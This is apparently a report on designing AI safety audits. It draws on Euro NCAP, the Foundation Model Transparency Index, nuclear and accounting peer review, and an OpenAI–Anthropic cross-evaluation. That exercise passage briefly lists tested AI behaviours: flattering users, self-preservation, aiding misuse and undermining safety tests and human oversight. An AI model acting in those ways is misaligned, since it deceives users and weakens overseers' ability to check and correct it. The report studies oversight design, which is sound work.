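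An AI scheme could use plain counts over two years. For example, it could put a criterion under review when at most one of 12 developers fails it in two successive audits. If each developer really has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the criterion, this would happen only about 8 per cent of the time. If the chance is 95 per cent, it would happen about 78 per cent of the time. With six developers, the scheme would need to wait for two audits with no failures at all, which would happen 7 per cent and 54 per cent of the time. (These figures treat the two years as independent. The same developers often pass or fail again, so mistaken reviews would be more common in practice.)

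Before removing a criterion it has reviewed, the scheme should consider trying out a stricter version for a year without scoring it. For example, if all 12 developers report incidents within a day, auditors could also record how many report them within an hour and how many fix the cause within a month. If the stricter version reveals important differences between developers, it can replace the old one the following year, and developers will have had a year's warning. If every developer meets the stricter version too, there is probably little left to measure.

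### Scheduled revision at Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that tests new cars in Europe and awards them up to five stars, revises its requirements on a schedule. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, says in Bodyshop Magazine's *Euro NCAP announces overhaul of testing procedures* that it re-examines the criteria for stars every three years. Manufacturers need a predictable schedule because they design cars years before selling them.

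The 2026 revision was the largest since Euro NCAP introduced its overall rating in 2009, according to La Tribune Auto's *Le protocole d'évaluation Euro NCAP des technologies de sécurité embarquées profondément renforcé*. Earlier tests concentrated on protecting adults, children and vulnerable road users, and on driver assistance. The new ones follow the stages of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Cars receive a percentage for each stage, and their star rating depends on meeting minimum scores in every stage. The rating protocol, Euro NCAP (2026), also lists prerequisites that link different parts of the assessment.

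Some of the new tests measure how well a feature works when the law already requires cars to have it. Since 2022, new types of car in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit, so having the feature no longer distinguishes new models from one another. Euro NCAP now checks how accurate the speed-limit information is on real roads as well as on a test track, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026) by ETSC, a road safety organisation.

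Euro NCAP will keep raising its requirements for five stars. From 2028, a car will need at least 80 per cent in each of the four stages, La Tribune Auto reports. As a transition, Euro NCAP is setting lower requirements for safe driving and crash avoidance in 2026 and 2027.

So far, the tougher rules have not made five stars, the highest rating, rare. The first two cars tested, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars (Euro NCAP, *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). In the September round, three of four cars did so with standard equipment (Pausa Caffè, *Euro NCAP*). In November, nine of the ten cars rated under the 2026 rules earned five stars (German news report, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). Over these three rounds, 14 of 16 cars earned five stars.

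The percentages behind the stars vary much more. The table gives some of them from Pausa Caffè and from *9 коли са отличници в последните краш тестове*, a report on the November round in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

| Car | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | Post-crash safety | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 74% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 5 |
| Geely E2 | 79% | 72% | 86% | 95% | 5 |
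| Škoda Peaq | 65% | 78% | 94% | 92% | 5 |
| Lepas L6 | 62% | 78% | 87% | 95% | 5 |
| Cupra Raval with optional safety pack | 72% | 77% | 91% | 95% | 5 |
| Cupra Raval, standard equipment | 58% | 66% | 91% | 95% | 4 |

None of the 12 cars that earned five stars with standard equipment in September and November reached 80 per cent for safe driving, so with the same scores all 12 would lose their fifth star under the 2028 requirement. Cars with the same rating can also perform very differently on individual tests. The BMW X5 and the Aion UT both have five stars, but the X5 identified the speed limit correctly 91 per cent of the time and the Aion UT 68 per cent.

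Several things could explain the high ratings. *Nouveaux tests Euro NCAP 2026* (Gemelli, 2026) reports that Euro NCAP had announced the update by November 2025 and given manufacturers dedicated documents. The soft landing also made the first two years easier, and manufacturers may have put forward the models they expected to do well. They may also have improved their cars to meet the new criteria, so the high pass rate doesn't mean that the revision failed. But because so many cars pass, a buyer choosing among the newest ones should look at the percentages.

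Car buyers also need to know the date of a safety rating. Euro NCAP ratings remain valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, so a showroom can contain five-star cars that met quite different requirements. For the same reason, an AI audit certificate should state which edition of the criteria the auditor used.

An AI scheme could copy the advance notice. For the incident-reporting test described earlier, it could require staff to report 14 of 20 planted incidents in 2027, 16 in 2028 and 18 in 2029. Elm, which reported 14, would pass in the first year and know how far it had to improve. Three years between revisions would probably be too long, since models overtook human experts on most of Ho and Berg's public biology tests in less time. A yearly review would suit AI better, as long as auditors changed only the criteria that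 needed it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose about subjects ranging from training data to effects on society. Its team used the same 100 yes-or-no indicators in 2023 and 2024, then replaced most of them in 2025. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

The rise in the average score from 37 to 58 was not a clean measure of improvement, because the team changed how it collected information. It searched for public information itself for the first edition, but for the second it asked companies to submit reports, which could include things they had never disclosed before. Wan and colleagues report that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise. That information did become public, but the first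 average would probably have been higher too if the team had asked for reports in 2023.

For 2025, the team kept nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. The highest score in 2024 was 85 and the average was far lower, so the old list was not saturated. The team revised it partly because some indicators had rewarded useless disclosures. A company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", whereas it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The team also wanted to cover newer subjects, such as synthetic training data and the protocols that AI agents use, and to ask more about the companies themselves, including how they organise their staff. Companies that say outsiders can reproduce their test results must now publish the code and prompts.

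Other changes made points easier to earn. When companies had disclosed nothing about a subject, the team often narrowed the question, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. A developer that rents its computers can now earn a point on energy use by explaining that it lacks the figures and naming the company that has them. These changes address the floor effect. Scores on acquiring training data ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in 2025, so that part of the index now separates companies well.

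Clearer wording may also have made the scoring more reliable. Agreement between the two scorers rose from about 85 per cent in each of the first two editions to 89 per cent in 2025, though part of that increase could be due to chance.

### Why the average fell by 17 points

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, announces the decline in its title but mentions the new criteria only in the text. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists "Companies score worse this year" as its first finding. But the group of companies also changed. Nine companies appeared in both editions, five left after 2024, and four joined in 2025: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The averages below separate these changes.

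| Companies in the average | Edition | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that returned | 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13, including four newcomers | 2025 | 41 |

Changes in which companies were scored explain about two thirds of the total fall of about 17 points. Nearly 3 points came from the departure of five fairly high-scoring companies, and more than 8 came from the arrival of the four newcomers. The nine returning companies' scores fell by only 6 points on average, and individual companies' scores moved in very different directions.

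| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

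All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The seven that did so both times lost only about 2 points on average, but IBM's large gain raised that average, and the median company among them lost 6 points. Not all of Anthropic's and Mistral's losses can be attributed to the missing reports, because Mistral's main model also changed, from one whose weights anyone could download in the 2024 edition to one whose weights were not openly available in 2025.

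The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team contacted them fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. The team used public sources to write reports for six companies, including all four newcomers. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54.

Some of that gap reflects information that only the companies had. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that require something already public, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. The companies that did not write reports therefore do seem less open, but the difference is much smaller than in the full scores.

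Some companies also disclosed less than they had before, a decline that harder questions don't explain. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had stated the type and number of chips it used, but later gave only the type. OpenAI's account of how it enforces its usage policies shrank from a detailed description of reviewers and automated systems to a brief mention.

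Readers cannot tell from the published scores how much of the returning companies' 6-point fall came from harder indicators. To find out, the team could have scored several companies' 2025 disclosures against both the old list and the new one. If the same disclosures earned a company 50 points on the old list and 40 on the new one, the new list would be 10 points harder for that company. Scoring three or four companies twice would take far less work than repeating the whole index.

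IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can meet nearly all of the new indicators, including six that no other company met. Competitors could learn from IBM's answers, most of which followed the format of the team's examples. The index now has little room to record further progress by IBM, but the next highest scores were 72 and 66, and most companies scored below 50. Making the whole list harder because of one company would push the other companies' scores towards zero. Adding a few harder indicators would be enough to give IBM something to aim for.

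### Anchor criteria

Anchor criteria are those that a scheme keeps unchanged between two editions so that readers can compare the scores. Suppose a scheme audits the same ten developers two years in a row on 40 equally weighted criteria. After the first year, it keeps 20 criteria as anchors and replaces the other 20 with harder ones.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor criteria | 85% | 88% |
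| Other 20 criteria | 75% (old) | 32% (new) |
| Overall average | 80% | 60% |

A newspaper that compared only the overall averages would report a sharp decline in safety, even though developers did slightly better on the criteria that stayed the same. If their scores on the discarded criteria had also risen by 3 points, the old list would have given an average of 83 per cent in the second year, which would make the new list about 23 points harder.

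The improvement on the anchors is uncertain. Ten developers and 20 anchors produce 200 results, so a rise from 85 to 88 per cent means six more passes. If ten results changed from a fail to a pass and four changed the other way, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in 11. The scheme's operators could reasonably report no sign of decline, but they would need more evidence to claim that practice had improved.

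Anchors need to vary in difficulty. If every developer already meets all of them, the results can get worse but can't show progress. The anchors should also come from every part of the audit, since developers might improve their security while neglecting their testing.

The evidence rule must stay the same too. If the first auditor accepts a policy on removing old accounts and the second checks the access logs, results on that anchor may fall even if developers' practices haven't changed. The new auditor could detect this by rescoring a few of the previous year's files. A criterion's meaning can also change as technology changes. "Tests each model before release" covered most of the risk when developers released every model they used, but it covers less when they use powerful models internally for months before releasing them.

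If developers know which criteria will stay, they may also concentrate on those anchors. A scheme can reduce this by announcing the full list of criteria for the next audit without saying which it intends to keep afterward. For tests with private content, such as planted incidents, it can reuse a few old incidents without telling anyone.

The 2025 transparency index had nine indicators that could serve as anchors for comparison with earlier editions. Wan and colleagues compared the nine returning companies' disclosures on these indicators, but reported examples instead of a combined score. Nine is a small share of 100 indicators, but a combined score would still have helped readers judge how much of the decline in scores was real. The Future of Life Institute's list changes less, which makes its editions easier to compare but slower to respond to new risks.

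### When payments for British doctors' indicators ended

An auditor who retires a criterion assumes that developers will keep meeting it, and evidence from British medicine gives reason to doubt this. Since 2004, the UK has paid general practices, the local clinics where most patients first see a doctor, for meeting a long list of quality indicators. In 2014, the health service in England stopped paying for some of them. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used electronic records from 2,819 English practices to compare 12 indicators that had lost their payments with six that had kept them.

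Recorded performance fell on all 12 indicators in the first year after payments for them ended. Records of lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell the most, by about 62 percentage points. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by about 12 points, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease by about 11. The six indicators that still earned payments changed little, so a general decline in record-keeping or care is an unlikely explanation.

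Doctors had to enter advice in the record themselves, and many may have kept talking to patients about exercise without noting it down. Laboratory results usually enter the record automatically, so the smaller falls on those indicators are better evidence that care changed. Minchin and colleagues concluded that both records and care had probably been affected.

AI developers might respond less strongly, because a practice loses income when a payment ends, while a developer that no longer earns a point may have other reasons to protect its models. But the distinction between manual and automatic records is still useful when retiring a criterion. If auditors stop asking whether managers signed off each safety test, staff may stop recording the sign-offs, and nobody could later tell whether the reviews still took place. Access logs for model weights would still exist because computers produce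 them automatically. A scheme should therefore require developers to keep the records for a retired criterion for several years, even if auditors rarely look at them.

### Dropping a criterion or continuing to check it

A scheme that stops scoring a criterion can drop it altogether, check it at random or keep it as an unscored minimum. Developers must still meet an unscored minimum, but they earn no points for it. Leaving saturated criteria out of the score makes the remaining scores easier to interpret. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each meet all 20 saturated criteria in an audit of 30, and Alder meets nine of the other ten while Birch meets four. Both look respectable with overall scores of 97 and 80 per cent, but they score 90 and 40 per cent on the ten criteria that separate developers.

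Checking the 20 saturated criteria every year still takes time that auditors could spend on harder questions. Auditors could instead check, say, four of the 20, drawn at random after they arrive so that the developer can't prepare for those four alone. Each criterion would then have a 20 per cent chance of being checked in any year. The table is based on the assumption that a check always reveals a lapse.

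| Choice for 20 retired criteria | Checks per developer each year | Chance of finding a lapse within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0 | None, unless an incident exposes it | None, unless an incident exposes it |
| Check four at random | 4 | 20% | 49% |
| Keep them all as unscored minimums | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Random checks are more useful if the four retired criteria are drawn separately for each developer. If all six developers in an industry let the same practice lapse, the chance that an auditor would find it in at least one of them within a year is 74 per cent with separate draws, but only 20 per cent with a single draw for all six. When auditors find a lapse at one developer, they should check that criterion at the others too, and start scoring it again if several have stopped meeting it.

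How to treat a criterion that most developers pass should depend mainly on how much harm a lapse could do before anyone noticed. Someone could steal model weights through a single forgotten account, so removing former employees' access should remain an unscored minimum that auditors check every year. Random checks would suit annual refresher training for staff, because a missed session does little immediate harm. A scheme can safely drop a criterion if a stricter one already covers it. For instance, if staff must report 18 of 20 planted incidents within a day, auditors don't need a separate criterion requiring the developer to have a way to report them.

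## Can peer review by other developers stay informative?

Peer review, in which an organisation's staff assess similar organisations, can stay informative for decades if a central body chooses the reviewers, grades what they find and can press the weakest members to improve. The US nuclear industry set up such a scheme after its worst accident. American accounting firms ran a looser scheme in which most firms chose their own reviewers. About 97 per cent of the reports were favourable, but their details still helped to predict trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but several conditions that helped the nuclear scheme are weak or missing in AI.

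### How the nuclear industry reviews its own plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, recommended changes to the regulator, the companies that ran reactors, staff training and emergency planning. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the four themes that the scholar Joseph Rees found in the commission's recommendations: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience, and professionalism.

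The companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which polices safety at their plants alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that membership is voluntary but that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Utility executives sit on INPO's board. A council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, advises them, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

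Before anyone visits a plant, INPO collects data on it, from the performance of single components to the number of unusual events. A company can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

A team that includes experienced staff from other plants then visits the site. It compares the plant's work with objectives and criteria that the utilities helped to write and promised to meet. If the visit or the continuous monitoring reveals a large enough gap, INPO writes an "area for improvement". INPO also gives the plant a numerical rating. It keeps its reports and ratings confidential.

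At a yearly conference, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The head of a company with a plant near the bottom is in the room with peers whose plants rank higher. The company may also face a financial cost, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

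INPO accredits each plant's training programmes separately from its overall rating, so a good rating can't hide poor training. It can place a weak programme on probation, which gives the plant a chance to repair it before losing accreditation. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

### Why the ratings can separate plants that all hold a licence

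Every operating nuclear plant has a licence, so readers can't use licences to tell which plants are better run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public grades help only a little. In its 2026 assessments, the commission put five reactors that needed somewhat more attention in the second of its five performance categories and all the others in the top one.

INPO can distinguish among the rest because it measures them against the industry's best practice, which is a higher standard than the legal minimum. Its teams also look more closely than the NRC's do. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's yearly ranking has no ties at the top, so they can't all share first place.

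A ranking always puts someone last, even when the differences are trivial. One way to check whether it reflects real differences is to see whether positions persist from year to year. If INPO ranked 50 plants at random, each plant in the bottom five would have a one in ten chance of being there again the next year. If four of the five were there again, the ranking would almost certainly reflect real differences. INPO could run this check easily, but outsiders can't because they never see the ranking.

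Secrecy probably makes the reviews more candid, since a plant manager who admits a fault to a visiting engineer doesn't expect to read about it in a newspaper. But it also keeps INPO's results from the people who live near a plant, while the utilities and, to some extent, their insurers and the regulator learn them.

### Has INPO made plants safer?

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, Rees judged self-regulation a surprising success. The title comes from the executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would damage every company, which gave each of them a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. According to an older account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry gave INPO "ample" authority to press individual members to change.

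The United States has not had a comparable accident since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because serious accidents are so rare. If they happened once every 16 years on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of going 47 years without one. The record therefore can't rule out a fairly high risk or show how much of any improvement was due to INPO.

Unplanned shutdowns are more useful for this purpose because they happen more often. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place, the INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. So utilities have a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice, which makes it harder to know what peer review would achieve where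 safety and profit conflict.

Other changes happened at the same time. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits 20 years of improvement to INPO, the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and the regulator's focus on the largest risks. No group of similar American plants stayed outside INPO, so there is nothing to compare its members with.

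Official accounts don't settle the matter either. The NRC oversees the same plants but partly relies on INPO to do so. INPO also helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the government's latest report under the international nuclear safety treaty. Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans to reduce NRC inspections. If that culture weakened, the first signs might appear in reports that the public can't read.

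Only one of the nine newcomers in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's voluntary programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, although another hoped to. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because INPO's model might not suit small reactors. Companies that have never run a reactor also haven't experienced the benefit of fewer shutdowns.

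### When accounting firms reviewed one another

American accounting firms check other companies' financial statements, and for about 25 years they also reviewed one another. Their professional body, the AICPA, started a voluntary review programme in 1977 after a series of corporate scandals, but too few firms joined. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies, reports that the US securities regulator then threatened to start government inspections. In 1988, the AICPA's members voted to make reviews compulsory, after rejecting the idea in an earlier vote.

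Each firm had a review every three years. The reviewers read its manuals, interviewed staff and examined the files from a selection of its audits. They then gave an unmodified (favourable), modified or adverse opinion. An unmodified opinion could still list significant weaknesses, as long as the reviewers didn't consider them serious.

Nearly all the opinions were the same. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) covers 1,982 reports from 1997 to 2007. Of these, 96.8 per cent were unmodified, 2.7 per cent modified and 0.5 per cent adverse. But nearly half of the unmodified reports listed at least one weakness. Knowing only which of the three opinions a firm received gives a reader 0.23 bits of information on average. Also knowing whether an unmodified report listed any weaknesses raises this to 1.19 bits, about five times as much.

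Clients seem to have noticed the difference. The table shows how the firms' number of publicly traded clients changed in the 12 months after a report.

| Result of the peer review | Reports | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 1,018 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Unmodified, at least one weakness | 900 | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Modified or adverse | 64 | 6.2% | 26.6% |

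Löhlein cites a survey in which almost two thirds of public companies' audit committees did not consider peer review reports when recommending an accounting firm, and other surveys in which bankers gave the reports little weight.

### How firms softened their reviews

In more than 90 per cent of cases, firms chose another firm to review them instead of a team assembled by the AICPA or an association of firms. They could also drop a reviewer they didn't like. Lennox and Pittman found that 18 of 26 firms (69 per cent) changed reviewer after a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 283 of 881 (32 per cent) after an unmodified one.

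This kind of shopping can raise the pass rate even if no reviewer becomes more lenient. Suppose half the available reviewers pass 90 per cent of deficient firms and the other half pass 20 per cent. If the AICPA assigned reviewers at random, 55 per cent of deficient firms would pass. If each firm instead keeps a reviewer who passes it and picks another at random after a failure, 67 per cent of deficient firms would pass at the second review, 74 per cent at the third, and eventually about 82 per cent.

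Two of the studies that Löhlein covers found that reviewers were more likely to give an unfavourable opinion when they competed directly with the firm under review. The studies measured competition by the distance between the firms' offices. These findings are evidence against critics' summary of peer review as mutual back-scratching. One of the two studies also found that firms that chose their reviewers got better results than those reviewed by a team the AICPA assembled. An older study found no relationship between the type of reviewer and the result.

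Firms had other ways to look good. In one survey, almost half admitted working on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth could choose which audits the reviewers examined, and most of these firms picked audits with little risk of criticism. The programme for firms without publicly traded clients kept its results confidential for several years, and almost two thirds of its firms called the process more cosmetic than substantial, compared with just over a third in the main programme.

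The scheme lost its credibility when the energy company Enron collapsed. In December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave a favourable review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. In 2002, Congress created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

### Did the reviews predict audit failure?

Peer reviews of accounting firms gave some information about audit quality, despite one notorious false pass. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) compared the reviews with the files of a company that insured accounting firms, treating a malpractice claim alleging negligence as a sign of a failed audit. The reviews' findings helped to predict such claims, and certain types of finding were especially useful. They were also associated with other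 signs of weak quality control or risky practices at the firms.

This is stronger evidence than clients' reactions because it concerns what went wrong, and clients can be mistaken about quality. It is imperfect because clients may sue over a sound audit or never discover a bad one, and firms that used one insurer may differ from the rest. But it suggests reviewers often recognised problems even though they rarely issued a bad verdict.

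Other studies have mixed results. Löhlein describes one in which peer-reviewed firms complied better with accounting rules than other firms, and another that found no significant relationship between taking part in peer review and violating auditing standards. Lennox and Pittman cite work by Gunny and Zhang in which the public inspector's reports helped distinguish the quality of clients' reported earnings, but peer reviews did not.

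### What changed when a public inspector took over

The accounting firms could no longer choose who examined them. The PCAOB selects its own inspectors, who averaged 12 years of experience in the profession but no longer work for the firms. Fees on publicly traded companies fund it. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and smaller firms every three years.

But the public learned less from the new reports. The PCAOB gives no overall opinion on a firm, and by law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months. The public part of a report lists only the faults in individual audits. If a similar inspector examined an AI developer, readers might learn that the company released one model without a safety review, but not that no one there was responsible for making sure reviews happened.

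Lennox and Pittman examined 545 of these reports, and 54 per cent listed at least one fault. Firms with bad reports did not lose significantly more clients than firms with good ones, but the differences were in the expected direction, so there could still have been a small effect. In the old peer reviews, by contrast, weaknesses in quality control had been the most informative part. Each weakness was associated with a change in clients roughly two to four times as large as the change associated with a fault in the conduct of audits.

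Peer review continued, but from 2004 it excluded audits of publicly traded companies, and clients reacted less to the reviewers' opinions. Accounting firms with unfavourable reviews were also more likely to leave the programme. Lennox and Pittman concluded that outsiders knew less about the quality of accounting firms than before.

The PCAOB apparently found the old peer reviews useful. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12.2 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share fell to 2.9 per cent for firms inspected in 2005 and to zero in 2006 and 2007, which suggests that the inspectors started with the firms that had been criticised in peer review.

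The change also gave up some expertise to gain independence. In studies that Löhlein reviews, accountants generally considered inspectors competent, but inspectors sometimes overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or misunderstood a technical subject. Many of the people who understand the newest AI training methods work for the developers, so replacing peers entirely could lose more expertise than it did in accounting.

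### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The tests used simulated settings, with some safeguards outside the models switched off, so the results describe the models themselves more than the products customers use.

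The exercise found differences between models. Bowman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, while two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more concerning, especially over misuse. Because Anthropic rated some of a competitor's models at least as highly as its own, the review was probably not just advertising.

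Both companies published their findings on 27 August 2025. Publishing at the same time means neither company can soften or sharpen its report after reading the other's. Using a competitor's tests also helps, because a developer can't have tuned its models to questions it has never seen. But the companies used different tests, so readers can't compare the two sets of scores directly. The results were also already dated when they appeared, because OpenAI had since released GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on flattery and false statements (OpenAI, 2025).

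This was an exchange of model evaluations, not an audit, so Birch could do well in such an exchange even if its staff had never read its incident policy.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a second arrangement, a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Each company would have the same kind of access as ordinary software customers and would not keep the data it obtained. That protects trade secrets, but it would also stop anyone from rescoring the conversations later to check whether a competitor had judged them fairly. An outside organisation could hold a sealed copy for that purpose.

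### Proposals for an industry body

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary safety schemes can make good use of developers' expertise and resources, and makes recommendations to national regulators and to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers.

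The Forum is the obvious starting point for an AI version of INPO. According to an article in Lawfare, every major developer of leading models except xAI belongs to it. The companies that signed the White House accord also meet regularly. But an association is comparable to INPO only if it can send a team into a member's offices, grade what the team finds and put pressure on a member that does badly.

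Most recent proposals instead copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Its rules are binding, and the government can approve or change them. Lawfare traces the idea's spread in 2026 from an article in April to a proposal from Google in June and an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in July. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan. Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

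Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be more voluntary than either model, because even INPO works alongside a regulator that can close a plant.

None of these plans requires peer review. A FINRA-style body could employ its own examiners instead of sending one developer's engineers to inspect another.

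### Do the conditions carry over to AI?

Utility executives expected to suffer for one another's mistakes, with good reason. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan stalled plans for new American reactors and led Germany to close all of its own. A disaster caused by one AI model could similarly bring strict rules for every developer. But after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a competitor within hours, so the competitor might gain. AI developers therefore probably share an interest in preventing catastrophes but have much less of one in improving each other's everyday practice.

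Insurers have less leverage over the largest developers. In the earlier insurance example, expected yearly losses at the safer and riskier developers differed by $10 million. If their premiums differed by the same amount, the difference would be 2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, but 0.02 per cent for one with $50 billion. A large developer could also go without insurance. Insurers might have more influence over smaller companies and those whose customers require them to be insured.

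The threat of government action helped both of the older schemes. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and accountants accepted compulsory reviews only after the securities regulator threatened to send in government inspectors. AI developers have less to fear from the Illinois law, because its fines are modest. A FINRA-style body under federal supervision would be closer to the nuclear arrangement, as long as the government could act when a developer ignored its peers.

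The largest difference between American utilities and AI developers is rivalry. Utilities mostly sell electricity in separate areas, so an engineer who visits another utility's control room doesn't learn how to take its customers. AI developers compete for the same users and staff, and a reviewer who examined how a rival trained a new model could take valuable ideas back to their own company. In accounting, close competitors were harsher reviewers, which might help expose faults but could also produce unfair failures.

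Retaliation is easier when there are only a few companies. Suppose each of six developers is reviewed every year by staff from two of the others, drawn at random. If Alder criticises Birch this year, there is a 40 per cent chance that Birch's staff will be among Alder's reviewers next year, so Alder might reasonably soften its criticism. With 27 companies, the number of INPO members in the older NRC account, the chance would be about 8 per cent.

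Antitrust law may limit cooperation between the companies. Lawyers have warned that coordination between the large AI laboratories could count as restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the US government consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thinks none is needed. Agreeing to delay new models would probably carry more legal risk than sharing security findings. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories could use calls for stricter safety to set the rules for everyone else and protect their lead.

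Because of these differences, a copy of INPO would be hard to set up for AI, but developers' staff could still contribute to a review that someone else controls. An independent body could choose the review team and have its own employees lead it. Engineers from competitors could help with subjects that reveal few commercial secrets, such as how a developer handles incidents or removes former employees' access to model weights. They could advise on which records to request without seeing the model's design, and the body's employees would write the findings so that no competitor decided the result. The body could publish each developer's unresolved weaknesses, including weaknesses in the developer's procedures, and report when they were fixed. To check the reviewers, it could occasionally plant a fault and see whether the competitors' engineers reported it.

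## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

It probably matters a great deal. In a randomised experiment in India, auditors whom factories chose and paid reported many illegal pollution readings as legal. When outsiders assigned, paid and checked the auditors, these false passes fell by about 80 per cent. The signatories of the White House accord will hire their own auditors, and new measures in California and Singapore don't stop developers from doing so.

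### How factories in Gujarat hired their auditors

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator.

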